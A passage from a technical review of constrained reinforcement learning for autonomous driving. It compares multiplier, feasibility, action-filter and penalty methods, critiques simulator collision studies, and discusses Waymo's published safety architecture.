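The next table compares the two approaches for a car 20 m away at 10 m/s, where the correct $\lambda$ is 11.1. Both start from $\lambda=5$, with a step size of 3 for the plain update and $\rho=3$ for the augmented one. The policy adapts fully to $\lambda$ before each update.

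| Round | Plain multiplier | With squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stops 9.8 m past the obstacle | 1.5 m past |
| 2 | 8.6 m short | 0.37 m past |
| 3 | 2.8 m past | 0.10 m past |
| 4 | 3.8 m short | 0.03 m past |
| 5 | 8.4 m past | 0.01 m past |

The plain update would settle with a step size below about 2.2, but this limit depends on the state and is only 0.08 for a car 60 m away. At that step size, removing 99% of a small error in the multiplier for a car 10 m away would take about 500 updates. With the squared penalty, the update is stable at all three distances for any positive $\rho$.

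Zhang and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks, with five training runs on each. The method had the best overall balance of return and violations, and training was much steadier than with Ma and colleagues' update. When they kept the squared penalty but went back to the plain gradient update for the network, training oscillated more, so matching explicit targets also helps keep training steady.

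There is also a proof that the multipliers converge to optimal values and that any limit of the sequence of policies is optimal. It assumes deterministic dynamics, networks that can represent every function exactly, and a policy that is fully optimised in each round. It also needs $F$ to be convex in the policy, so that a blend of two safe policies is safe. Driving violates the convexity assumption. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, averaging their steering angles gives a policy that drives straight into it.

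The experiments also relax the constraint to avoid overcautious policies. In them, $F$ is the discounted number of future violations and can be as high as 0.1. At the $\gamma=0.99$ used in training, a policy that is certain to commit a one-step violation 230 steps ahead would satisfy the relaxed constraint.

### Learning at different speeds

Yu and colleagues combine a multiplier network with the worst future violation. Their Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning makes four updates from each recorded step:

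- The reward critic moves towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state.
- The safety critic moves towards the discounted worst violation, computed from $h$ now and the critic's own estimate at the next state.
- The policy moves towards actions with a higher value of reward minus $\lambda(s)$ times worst violation.
- The multiplier rises where the predicted worst violation is positive and falls where it is negative.

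The critics must learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. A policy update is useful only if the critics describe the current policy, and a multiplier update only if the policy has adapted to the current multiplier. In the theory, the step sizes shrink at different rates. For example, update number $k$ could use $k^{-0.6}$ for the critics, $k^{-0.8}$ for the policy and $k^{-1}$ for the multiplier. After a million updates, the critics' step size is then about 16 times the policy's, and the policy's is about 16 times the multiplier's.

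Under these conditions, Yu and colleagues prove that training converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change can improve. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, trips of limited length, smooth networks, and at least one policy that is safe from every feasible starting state. Cars don't meet the first assumption because their states and actions are continuous, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions "may be strict and ideal". A locally optimal policy may also be much worse than the best one. For example, it might always wait behind an obstacle that it could pass.

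The multiplier also needs an upper limit, because it would otherwise grow without bound in infeasible states. At the limit, the violation dominates the objective, so training pushes the policy to minimize the unavoidable violation. The method matches the original problem exactly only as the limit goes to infinity. In the braking task, for example, a car 6 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s needs a multiplier above 100. With a limit of 100, it would brake at a rate that stops it about 0.7 m past the obstacle.

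The safety guarantee also depends on the starting states used in training. Yu and colleagues prove that if the starting states cover the maximum feasible region, any policy that meets their constraint is safe throughout that region. A policy trained only from 20 m at 10 m/s has no such guarantee at 30 m/s.

In one test, a simulated drone had to follow a circle that extended above and below its permitted heights. The policy trained with a safety constraint at every future step ended with no violations and followed the circle closely wherever the height limits allowed. A policy trained with a hand-designed barrier function also avoided violations, but only moved horizontally. Policies trained with a fixed penalty or a limit on discounted cost had higher returns but kept breaking the height limits.

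### Feasible policy iteration

A multiplier makes one objective serve both feasible and infeasible states. Feasible policy iteration, which Yang and colleagues use, gives them separate objectives. Each round evaluates the current policy's return $V$ and feasibility function $F$, and then changes the policy according to the state:

- Inside the current feasible region, where $F\le0$, the new policy takes the action with the highest return among those that keep the next state inside the region.
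- Outside it, the new policy takes the action that leads to the lowest $F$.

With exact calculations, the region cannot shrink. From any state inside it, the old policy's action leads to another state inside it, so at least one permitted action always exists. The new policy uses only permitted actions, so it never leaves the region. Its return inside the region cannot fall, because the old action is still available.

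A policy's feasible region grows when the next policy's actions bring the car into it from outside. Suppose the first policy always brakes at 2 m/s², so that it needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s. At that speed, a car 15 m from an obstacle is outside the region. The next policy brakes fully there, and after 0.3 seconds the car is about 12.5 m from the obstacle and moving at 7.1 m/s, so braking at 2 m/s² is now enough. Full braking also brings the car into the region from any other starting distance above 5 m at 10 m/s. In continuous time and with exact functions, a single round would therefore reach the maximum feasible region.

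Training takes much longer with neural networks because each iteration changes them only slightly and $F$ is itself an estimate. In Yang and colleagues' braking runs, the feasible regions were small at iteration 10, but at iteration 10,000 they were almost as large as the maximum feasible region. The argument that the region never shrinks doesn't apply to such runs, because an error in the sign of $F$ near the region's edge can let the car leave it.

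The method also has trouble with larger problems. Zhang and colleagues included a version of it in their comparison, and in the harder tasks, where a robot had to press buttons while avoiding hazards, it was too cautious and earned less return.

### When outcomes are random

A policy update can also break a constraint that the previous policy satisfied. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, by Zhao and colleagues, addresses this by limiting how much the policy may change at once. The method constrains the expected cost of the worst step in a trip. Each update looks for the policy with the highest estimated return that satisfies

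$$J_D(\pi_k)+\mathbb{E}[A_D]+2(H+1)\,\epsilon\sqrt{\delta/2}\;\le\;w .$$

The first term is the current policy's expected worst cost and the second is the estimated change under the new policy. The third is a safety margin, needed because the new policy will visit different states from those in the data. Here $H$ is the number of steps in a trip, $\delta$ limits how far the policy may move, $\epsilon$ is the largest expected change in cost at any state, and $w$ is the limit.

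If the program solves this problem exactly, every new policy meets the limit in expectation, even during training. A similar bound limits how far the return can fall in one update. But the margin grows with the length of the trip, and for 1,000 steps and $\delta=0.01$ it is about 142 times $\epsilon$. In one test task, however, the estimated bound exceeded the true cost by only about 0.001 when the true cost was between 0.01 and 0.05.

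In practice, the program estimates each term from samples and simplifies the problem to solve it quickly. If no policy within reach satisfies the inequality, the program makes an update that only reduces the cost. In simulated tests with a cost limit of zero, the policies ended with costs near zero, lower than those of the other methods. Zhao and colleagues note that the policies can still violate the constraint in use, because the guarantee covers only the expected value.

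Ganai and colleagues take a different approach to chance. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\phi^*(s))\,V(s)-\phi^*(s)\,V_c(s)\right],$$

where $\phi^*(s)$ is the probability of a violation under the safest policy and $V_c$ is the discounted sum of violations. They also require $V_c=0$ from every feasible starting state. In a deterministic world $\phi^*$ is either 0 or 1, so the policy has the same two aims as in feasible policy iteration. With random dynamics, a state with $\phi^*=0.1$ gives 90% of the weight to return and 10% to reducing violations.

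Summing violations also gives the policy credit for preventing a smaller violation, whereas a method based on the maximum counts only the largest. Ganai and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy, the same kind of guarantee that Yu and colleagues have.

### Removing or correcting unsafe actions

All the methods so far train the policy to prefer safe actions. A program can instead make unsafe actions unavailable. This works most simply with Q-learning, which estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action and picks the highest. Kalweit and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, restrict the choice to the safe actions $A_{\text{safe}}$, both when the car acts and when the program updates its estimates:

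$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\max_{a'\in A_{\text{safe}}(s')}Q(s',a').$$

Restricting the update to safe actions, as well as the car's choice of action, can improve the return. Suppose the braking task's values come from ordinary Q-learning, and the program removes unsafe actions only when the car acts. The values are then learned as if the car could coast forever, so coasting always has the highest value. Starting 20 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, the car coasts until it is 6 m away, then brakes almost fully until it stops at the obstacle. This is safe, but the return at $\gamma=0.99$ is −785. With the restriction in the update, the values include the effect of later braking, and the best policy brakes early for a return of about −198.

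When actions are continuous, a safety filter can correct the policy's choice. It replaces the proposed action $a_{\text{prop}}$ with the nearest safe one:

$$a_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_a\|a-a_{\text{prop}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad F^*(s')\le0 .$$

If the policy proposes braking at 2 m/s² when the car is 6 m away at 10 m/s, the filter raises this to 5 m/s², the weakest braking that keeps the next state feasible. With an exact $F^*$ and correct dynamics, a car that starts in a feasible state never violates the constraint, however poor the policy is. But the filter does not make the policy better at the task. If training ignores the filter, the car can end up braking late, as in the Q-learning example.

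The guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. A filter that assumes the car can brake at 10 m/s² lets it coast until it is 6 m from the obstacle. If the road is wet and allows only 5 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 6.5 m/s.

Without a model, the filter has to use a learned critic to judge which actions are safe. Zhao and colleagues describe several designs. One draws new actions from the policy until the critic rates one as safe, which can be slow. Another adjusts the action in small steps until the critic rates it as safe. A third replaces the critic with a linear approximation, so that the nearest safe action is quick to compute. They tested two filters, and neither brought violations close to zero. They attribute the third design's failure to its linear approximation, which was inaccurate for robots with strongly nonlinear dynamics.

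### Violations during training

Almost all of these guarantees apply to the policy at the end of training. Yu and colleagues say their method is designed for safety after convergence and has more violations early on because it explores up to the edge of the feasible region.

Zhao and colleagues state that guaranteeing safety at every step of training is impossible without prior knowledge of the dynamics. Suppose a car has only ever coasted or braked lightly, and the program has not been told how hard the car can brake. Its data are equally consistent with a limit of 10 m/s² and a limit of 5 m/s², and no learning algorithm can use those data to determine which is correct. If the car first brakes hard when it is 6 m from an obstacle and moving at 10 m/s, it stops in time with the higher limit and crashes with the lower one.

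A distance-based $h$ can reduce the number of violations, because the learner can use near misses to estimate roughly where the constraint boundary lies, though its estimates of the danger in states it hasn't tried are still guesses.

| Method | What it needs | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| Single multiplier | Costs from trips | Expected |
| Multiplier network | Costs or $h$ at visited states | Expected |
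| Feasible policy iteration with networks | $h$ at visited states | Expected |
| State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization | Costs from new trips with each policy | Limited in expectation if each update is exact |
| Action removal or filter with a known safe set | $h$ and a model of the dynamics | None if the model is correct |
| Filter with a learned critic | Recorded trips that include violations | Expected while the critic learns |

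Zhao and colleagues first trained the policies without any constraint for a third of the training period, to give the learned filters in their comparison enough data. The filters learned to recognise danger from the resulting violations.

Developers can train the policy in a simulator, where violations harm nobody, or start from recorded drives. They can also begin with a cautious filter based on a pessimistic model and relax it as data accumulate. If the filter assumes the car can brake at only 5 m/s², the car stops safely on both the dry and the wet road. It starts braking earlier than necessary on the dry road, but measurements from those stops could justify a less cautious limit.

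## What have driving experiments and deployed vehicles shown?

A fair test of the constrained formulation would train the same driving program twice, once with a constraint and once with a well-chosen penalty, and compare the number of collisions in identical traffic. Most published experiments also change other things, such as the network, the information it receives or the way the car picks its actions. A lower collision rate then shows that the changes work together, but not which of them reduced collisions. Nearly all of the evidence comes from simulators.

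### A safe-distance rule on the highway

In an early comparison on highway lane changes in 2020, Kalweit and colleagues tested constrained Q-learning, which allows only safe actions, against reward shaping and a Lagrange multiplier. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, constrained Q-learning performed best in those tests.

The method in that 2026 paper also blocks unsafe actions. In the CARLA driving simulator, a car can speed up, slow down, keep its speed or change lanes. At every step, a rule calculates the safe distance to the cars ahead, behind and in the next lane, and rejects any action it classes as unsafe. Among the traffic experiments described here, this comes closest to enforcing $h\le0$ at every step. The reward is the car's speed divided by the desired speed while the distances are safe, and zero otherwise.

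The next table gives the share of test trips with a collision. The penalty-only policy is an ordinary deep Q-network rewarded for speed and penalized for collisions. In the last three rows, drivers in the next lane sometimes cut in when the car is close.

| Task | Penalty only | Lagrange multiplier | Unsafe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway | 91.4% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Merging | 2.7% | 42.9% | 0% |
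| Exiting | 37.9% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Two-lane highway with cut-ins | 95.0% | 62.1% | 7.1% |
| Merging with cut-ins | 38.0% | 51.3% | 4.6% |
| Exiting with cut-ins | 72.5% | 35.8% | 7.3% |

Blocking unsafe actions gave the lowest collision rate in every task. The comparison with penalties is much less convincing, because the paper reports no search for better penalty weights. The cars under test could not exceed 10 m/s, and the surrounding traffic started at 5 to 6 m/s. A policy that crashes on 91% of trips at these speeds has hardly learned to drive. The multiplier, which limits only the expected cost, did better than the penalty in three tasks and worse in the other three.

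When another car cuts in, the cars ahead and behind can both be too close while the next lane is occupied. No available action then satisfies the safe-distance constraint, but the car has to do something, so the rule classes keeping the current speed as safe. This explains the crashes after cut-ins, which happened on 13.4% of trips with more than two lanes.

How the rule defined danger had a large effect on collisions. The study includes two simpler programs that also block unsafe actions. One of them also treats a car straddling the line as a danger to both lanes, and re-evaluates which lane to head for if the car under test is caught between two. On the two-lane highway with cut-ins, this program avoided a collision on 87.5% of trips, compared with 38.0% for the other.

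All of these programs received the exact positions and speeds of other vehicles from the simulator, so they faced no sensor errors. The low speed limit also kept stopping distances short, since a car braking at 6 m/s² stops from 10 m/s in about 8 m. Even if 1,000 independent merging trips produce no collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about one in 330 trips, at 95% confidence.

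### Junctions without traffic lights

Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, simulated left turns, right turns and straight crossings at a junction without signals. They used highway-env, a lightweight traffic simulator, and started each trip with ten other vehicles moving at 6 to 10 m/s. Each training run covered 10,000 trips, and the tests covered 500 trips for each manoeuvre. (The text gives five training runs per method, while the captions of the training curves give three.)

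The reward adds 100 for arriving and subtracts 50 for a collision, with further terms for speed, lane position, smoothness and distance to the destination. To calculate the cost, the program forecasts each vehicle's path, assuming it keeps its present speed and turning rate, then enlarges the vehicles by 20 to 50% and adds a cost wherever they overlap.

The method then limits the expected discounted cost from each state to 0.05. This is stricter than limiting the average cost over trips but weaker than requiring $h\le0$ at every step. When a learned critic estimates that a proposed action would exceed the limit, the program adjusts the action in up to 50 small steps. The study also tested versions with some components missing, which showed roughly what each component contributed.

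| Version | Collisions, average of three manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic with the collision penalty | 15.2% |
| The same with an extra penalty for closeness | 13.7% |
| Soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier | 12.6% |
| Multiplier and correction of actions | 7.6% |
| New network without the cost limit | 4.3% |
| New network, multiplier and correction of actions | 1.6% |

The multiplier alone had a collision rate 1.1 percentage points lower than the closeness penalty, but each method's results varied by about 4 points. Correcting individual actions made a larger difference. This favours checking each step over using a multiplier alone, although the critic used in those checks is only an estimate.

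The network produced the largest single improvement. It uses attention, which lets the policy give more weight to the vehicles that matter most, and its output doesn't depend on the order in which the vehicles are listed. With this network and no cost limit, collisions fell from 15.2% to 4.3%. Adding the cost limit and the corrections removed more than half of the remaining collisions. Most of the improvement between the first and last rows therefore came from better perception of the scene rather than from the constraint.

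Leng and colleagues give one set of penalty weights and do not mention tuning them. These weights may have been poor, since plain soft actor-critic averaged 12.3 m/s in left turns although the reward's target speed was 9 m/s. They attribute similar behaviour in their other baselines to negative rewards that build up over time, so a policy earns more reward by hurrying. A better-balanced reward might have prevented some of these collisions without any constraint.

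Two papers from September 2026 criticise fixed safety constraints. One of them, *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, from the same group at Tongji University, argues that a fixed safety filter intervenes just as strongly when the policy is reliable as when it is not, so the car brakes too early and yields too often. The proposed filter uses a barrier function and becomes stricter or looser depending on the policy's uncertainty, measured partly by how much several networks disagree. The paper claims that this method balances safety and efficiency better than other safe learning methods at simulated junctions, including in unfamiliar situations.

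Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, object that a fixed cost can lead a car to act the same way whether a nearby car is going straight or about to turn. Their program predicts how the encounter will develop. It uses a policy with a limit on cumulative cost in ordinary traffic and switches in an emergency to one that chooses only from a safe set of actions. They report higher success rates and shorter completion times than earlier methods. Both papers change the constraint function $h$ more than the principle behind it, by including what other drivers may do next or how reliable the program's own estimates are.

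### Longer city routes

In *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested driving methods in the traffic simulator SUMO on two junctions without signals, a stretch with two sets of traffic lights, and a long route with a roundabout and a highway. They trained each method five times. Their own method learns a model of how surrounding vehicles will respond and limits the expected risk a few steps ahead. The risk score is 90% predicted cost and 10% uncertainty, so this constraint also limits an expected value.

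| Method | Collisions, all scenarios | Collisions, long route |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 12% | 25% |
| Soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier | 10% | 18% |
| Thomas and colleagues' calculated penalty | 10% | 21% |
| An earlier method that adds a learned "fear" signal | 7% | 14% |
| The new method | 4% | 6% |

The second and third rows compare a multiplier with a penalty whose size is set by a formula. The two methods have the same overall collision rate. However, only the penalty method learns a model of its surroundings, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of using a penalty instead of a multiplier.

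Hu and colleagues say they carefully tuned the settings of all the baselines. But their reward subtracts only 1 for a collision, while driving at 10 m/s earns 1 per step at the two junctions and 2 per step elsewhere. In the earlier example with rewards between 0 and 1, Thomas and colleagues' formula required a one-off penalty of about 35. The 12% collision rate of plain soft actor-critic is therefore weak evidence of what a penalty of the right size could achieve.

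The new method also combines its constraint with a penalty. When a step turns out to be unsafe, the program replaces all later rewards with a large negative value, calculated using Thomas and colleagues' formula with an extra term for the multiplier. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the much larger penalty. The winning methods in the highway and junction studies kept a collision penalty too. In the highway study's merging and exiting tasks, the penalty was 320, equal to the highest possible reward for a whole trip.

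The methods also differed more in dense traffic and on the long route than in light traffic, where plain soft actor-critic had a collision on about 1% of left turns, compared with 2% for the new method. A simple rule-based controller, which follows the car ahead at a distance based on speed, matched the new method's 3% collision rate at the traffic lights in dense traffic, but had a collision on 32% of trips on the long route.

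### Recorded traffic

Real traffic is more varied than the traffic a simulator generates. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* uses scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan, two collections of recorded driving. The MetaDrive simulator replays the scenes and lets the surrounding vehicles react to the car. From each collection, the researchers used 5,000 scenes for training and another 1,000 for testing.

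The reward counts metres of progress and subtracts penalties for a wrong heading or lane position. Arriving adds 10, and ending the trip any other way subtracts 5. Each step in which the car is in a collision or off the road adds 2 to a separate cost. Five learning algorithms limit the expected total of this cost. The study trained each algorithm with and without an extra network that predicts how many steps remain before the next violation, up to 60 steps ahead. There were four training runs per algorithm, each 3.84 million steps long.

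The table gives the change when the policy receives these predictions. Success means reaching the destination, and the cost is the average per trip.

| Algorithm | Success, Waymo scenes | Cost, Waymo scenes | Success, nuPlan scenes | Cost, nuPlan scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 88% → 82% | 2.00 → 1.52 | 79% → 78% | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 81% → 90% | 2.03 → 1.54 | 72% → 66% | 1.57 → 1.15 |
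| TRPO-PID | 67% → 92% | 1.15 → 1.22 | 52% → 71% | 2.49 → 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 82% → 83% | 2.61 → 1.60 | 92% → 74% | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 89% → 93% | 1.96 → 1.25 | 78% → 85% | 3.24 → 2.75 |

Only P3O, which penalises expected cost above its limit, improved on all four measures. The other results depend heavily on the algorithm and the data. With TRPO-PID, for example, the predictions raised the success rate on nuPlan scenes by 19 points but more than doubled the cost.

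None of these policies came close to satisfying the constraint at every step. The lowest average cost on the Waymo scenes was 1.15, about seven times the cost of replaying what the human driver did. The best policies still left the road on 9% of trips in those scenes. Some trips that left the road also counted as successes. CPO without predictions reached its destination on 88% of trips and left the road on 16%, so it must have done both on at least 4%.

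The researchers tested for statistical significance by comparing the two versions of each algorithm scene by scene. The test shows that the trained policies differ, but not that retraining would give the same difference. The researchers also report effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.86, which they call large. By their formula, a rise in success from 81% to 90% over 1,000 scenes could produce an effect size of at most about 0.3. The reported values make sense only if the researchers left out the many scenes in which both versions did equally well.

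The predictions helped more clearly when the researchers added noise to the simulated lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances. CPO's average cost rose from about 2 to over 10 at fairly low noise levels, but with the predictions it stayed below 3 at every level tested. CPO with predictions reached its destination on 83% of nuPlan scenes after training on the Waymo scenes, compared with 78% after training on nuPlan itself. The Waymo scenes are busier, with an average of 85 vehicles compared with nuPlan's 52, so the policy may have learned to handle a wider range of situations.

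The study does not include a version that relies only on a fixed collision penalty, so it shows how to improve policies with a limit on expected cost, but not whether such a limit is better than a penalty.

### What rewards alone achieve at a larger scale

The best results without a separate constraint come from far more training. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which many copies of one policy drive among each other. The policy is rewarded for reaching a goal and penalized for faults such as collisions and leaving the road. It trained on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, without any human driving data. It then set records on three driving benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

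The junction study's best method had collisions on 1.6% of trips, which lasted at most 25 seconds each, so it averaged at least one collision per 26 minutes of driving. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because every trip in the junction study included a difficult crossing and the traffic behaved differently. Still, the gap is large enough to show that penalties can produce policies that crash less often than every few trips.

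The scale of training is also relevant to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' objection that accidents are too rare for a program to learn from a penalty. GIGAFLOW simulates 42 years of driving per hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. At that speed, an incident that happens once in 17.5 years of driving occurs more than twice an hour. The objection still applies to learning on real roads, where no fleet can gather experience this way.

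*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) rewards the car mainly for how much of the route it completes, whereas many driving rewards add up separate terms for progress, position and heading. Serious faults end the trip, so the car loses the reward it could still have earned, and milder ones reduce the reward by a percentage. Designers therefore don't have to choose how many points to deduct for a collision.

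They trained on 300 million steps in CARLA, about 80 times as many as in the study with Waymo and nuPlan scenes and 600 times as many as in the highway study. The policy scored 64 out of 100 on longest6 v2, a CARLA benchmark of long routes that lowers the score for each fault. Other reinforcement learning methods with more complicated rewards did far worse, but a score of 64 still leaves room for many faults. A version trained on 500 million steps in nuPlan scored 91.3 when the other traffic repeated its recorded movements and 90.6 when it reacted to the car.

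Both studies show that a simple reward can produce good driving given enough simulated experience. Neither trained a constrained policy at the same scale, and a constraint might have done as well or better. Like the highway study, both gave the policy accurate information about surrounding traffic, so the results concern planning and not perception.

### Trials on real roads

Guan, Ren and colleagues (2021) at Tsinghua University reported testing a policy trained with constraints, both in simulation and on real roads with complicated traffic. Their paper, *Integrated Decision and Control*, describes a method that first computes several candidate paths from the fixed features of the road. A neural network, trained offline to solve the constrained path-following problems approximately, then picks a path and steers the car along it while keeping the car at a distance from moving traffic. Jiang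 and colleagues later extended the framework to pedestrians, bicycles and traffic lights, and their work is the source of the circle-based distance constraints described earlier.

The road tests show that a policy of this kind can control a real car in traffic, but they can't establish a collision rate. A trial of 100 trips without a crash would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 3% per trip, which is higher than some methods achieved in simulation.

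In these experiments, people drove mainly in simulators. The highway study and the study by Hu and colleagues each had ten people drive the same simulated scenarios with a steering wheel and pedals. Both studies report that their learned policy did better than the people overall. People in a simulator lack some of the cues of a real road and risk nothing by crashing, so these results are weak evidence of how the policies would compare with human drivers in traffic.

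### What deployed fleets disclose

Commercial robotaxis provide the largest body of real driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a planner that turns sensor data into proposed trajectories and a separate onboard system that checks each one against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws". If a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision, the checking system acts as what Waymo calls a "hard backstop".

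In this report's terms, this is a safety filter. In practice it closely resembles the constraint $h\le0$, since it applies to each trajectory separately and doesn't let good driving elsewhere make up for a violation. The description doesn't show that Waymo trains its planner to maximise a discounted return subject to that constraint, because a company can put the same filter behind a planner trained by imitation, rewards and penalties, or a mixture of methods. The training method affects how the car drives, since a policy trained without regard to its filter can brake late, as in the braking task.

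Waymo describes the filter as a separate "AI-based safety system" that draws on reinforcement learning and on reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it isn't a purely mathematical check either. The limits may be exact, but deciding whether a trajectory would break them requires a forecast of what other road users will do. If part of that forecast is learned, the filter can make mistakes, like the learned critics in the experiments above.

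Waymo says it separates the planner from the independent check for transparency. When a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands, it is hard to tell why the car acted as it did. An independent check has explicit limits that engineers can inspect, whatever happens inside the planner. Waymo calls this arrangement "non-negotiable" for expanding driverless operation safely.

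Waymo also trains and tests in simulations where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, and says that this feedback is essential for techniques such as reinforcement learning. Another AI system, the Waymo Critic, looks for undesirable behaviour in road driving and in simulation. It checks safety, compliance with traffic laws, smooth progress and comfortable braking. The company says that without a separate critic, the driving system could be "grading its own homework". The critic could supply rewards, constraints or only reports for engineers, so these descriptions do not identify the objective that the planner optimises.

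Waymo also says its safety data show that the system is already making roads safer where it operates. Even if Waymo is right, the data reflect the whole system, including cameras, lidar, radar, detailed maps, the planner and the filter. They can't show how much of the safety comes from the filter, let alone whether a constrained training objective would improve on whatever the company uses now.

Researchers at two other developers have described similar designs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye proposed an untrained planner in 2016, and Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy proposed rulebooks in 2019. Both designs place the safety rules outside the learned policy, as Waymo's does, but the papers don't establish what those companies' vehicles run today.
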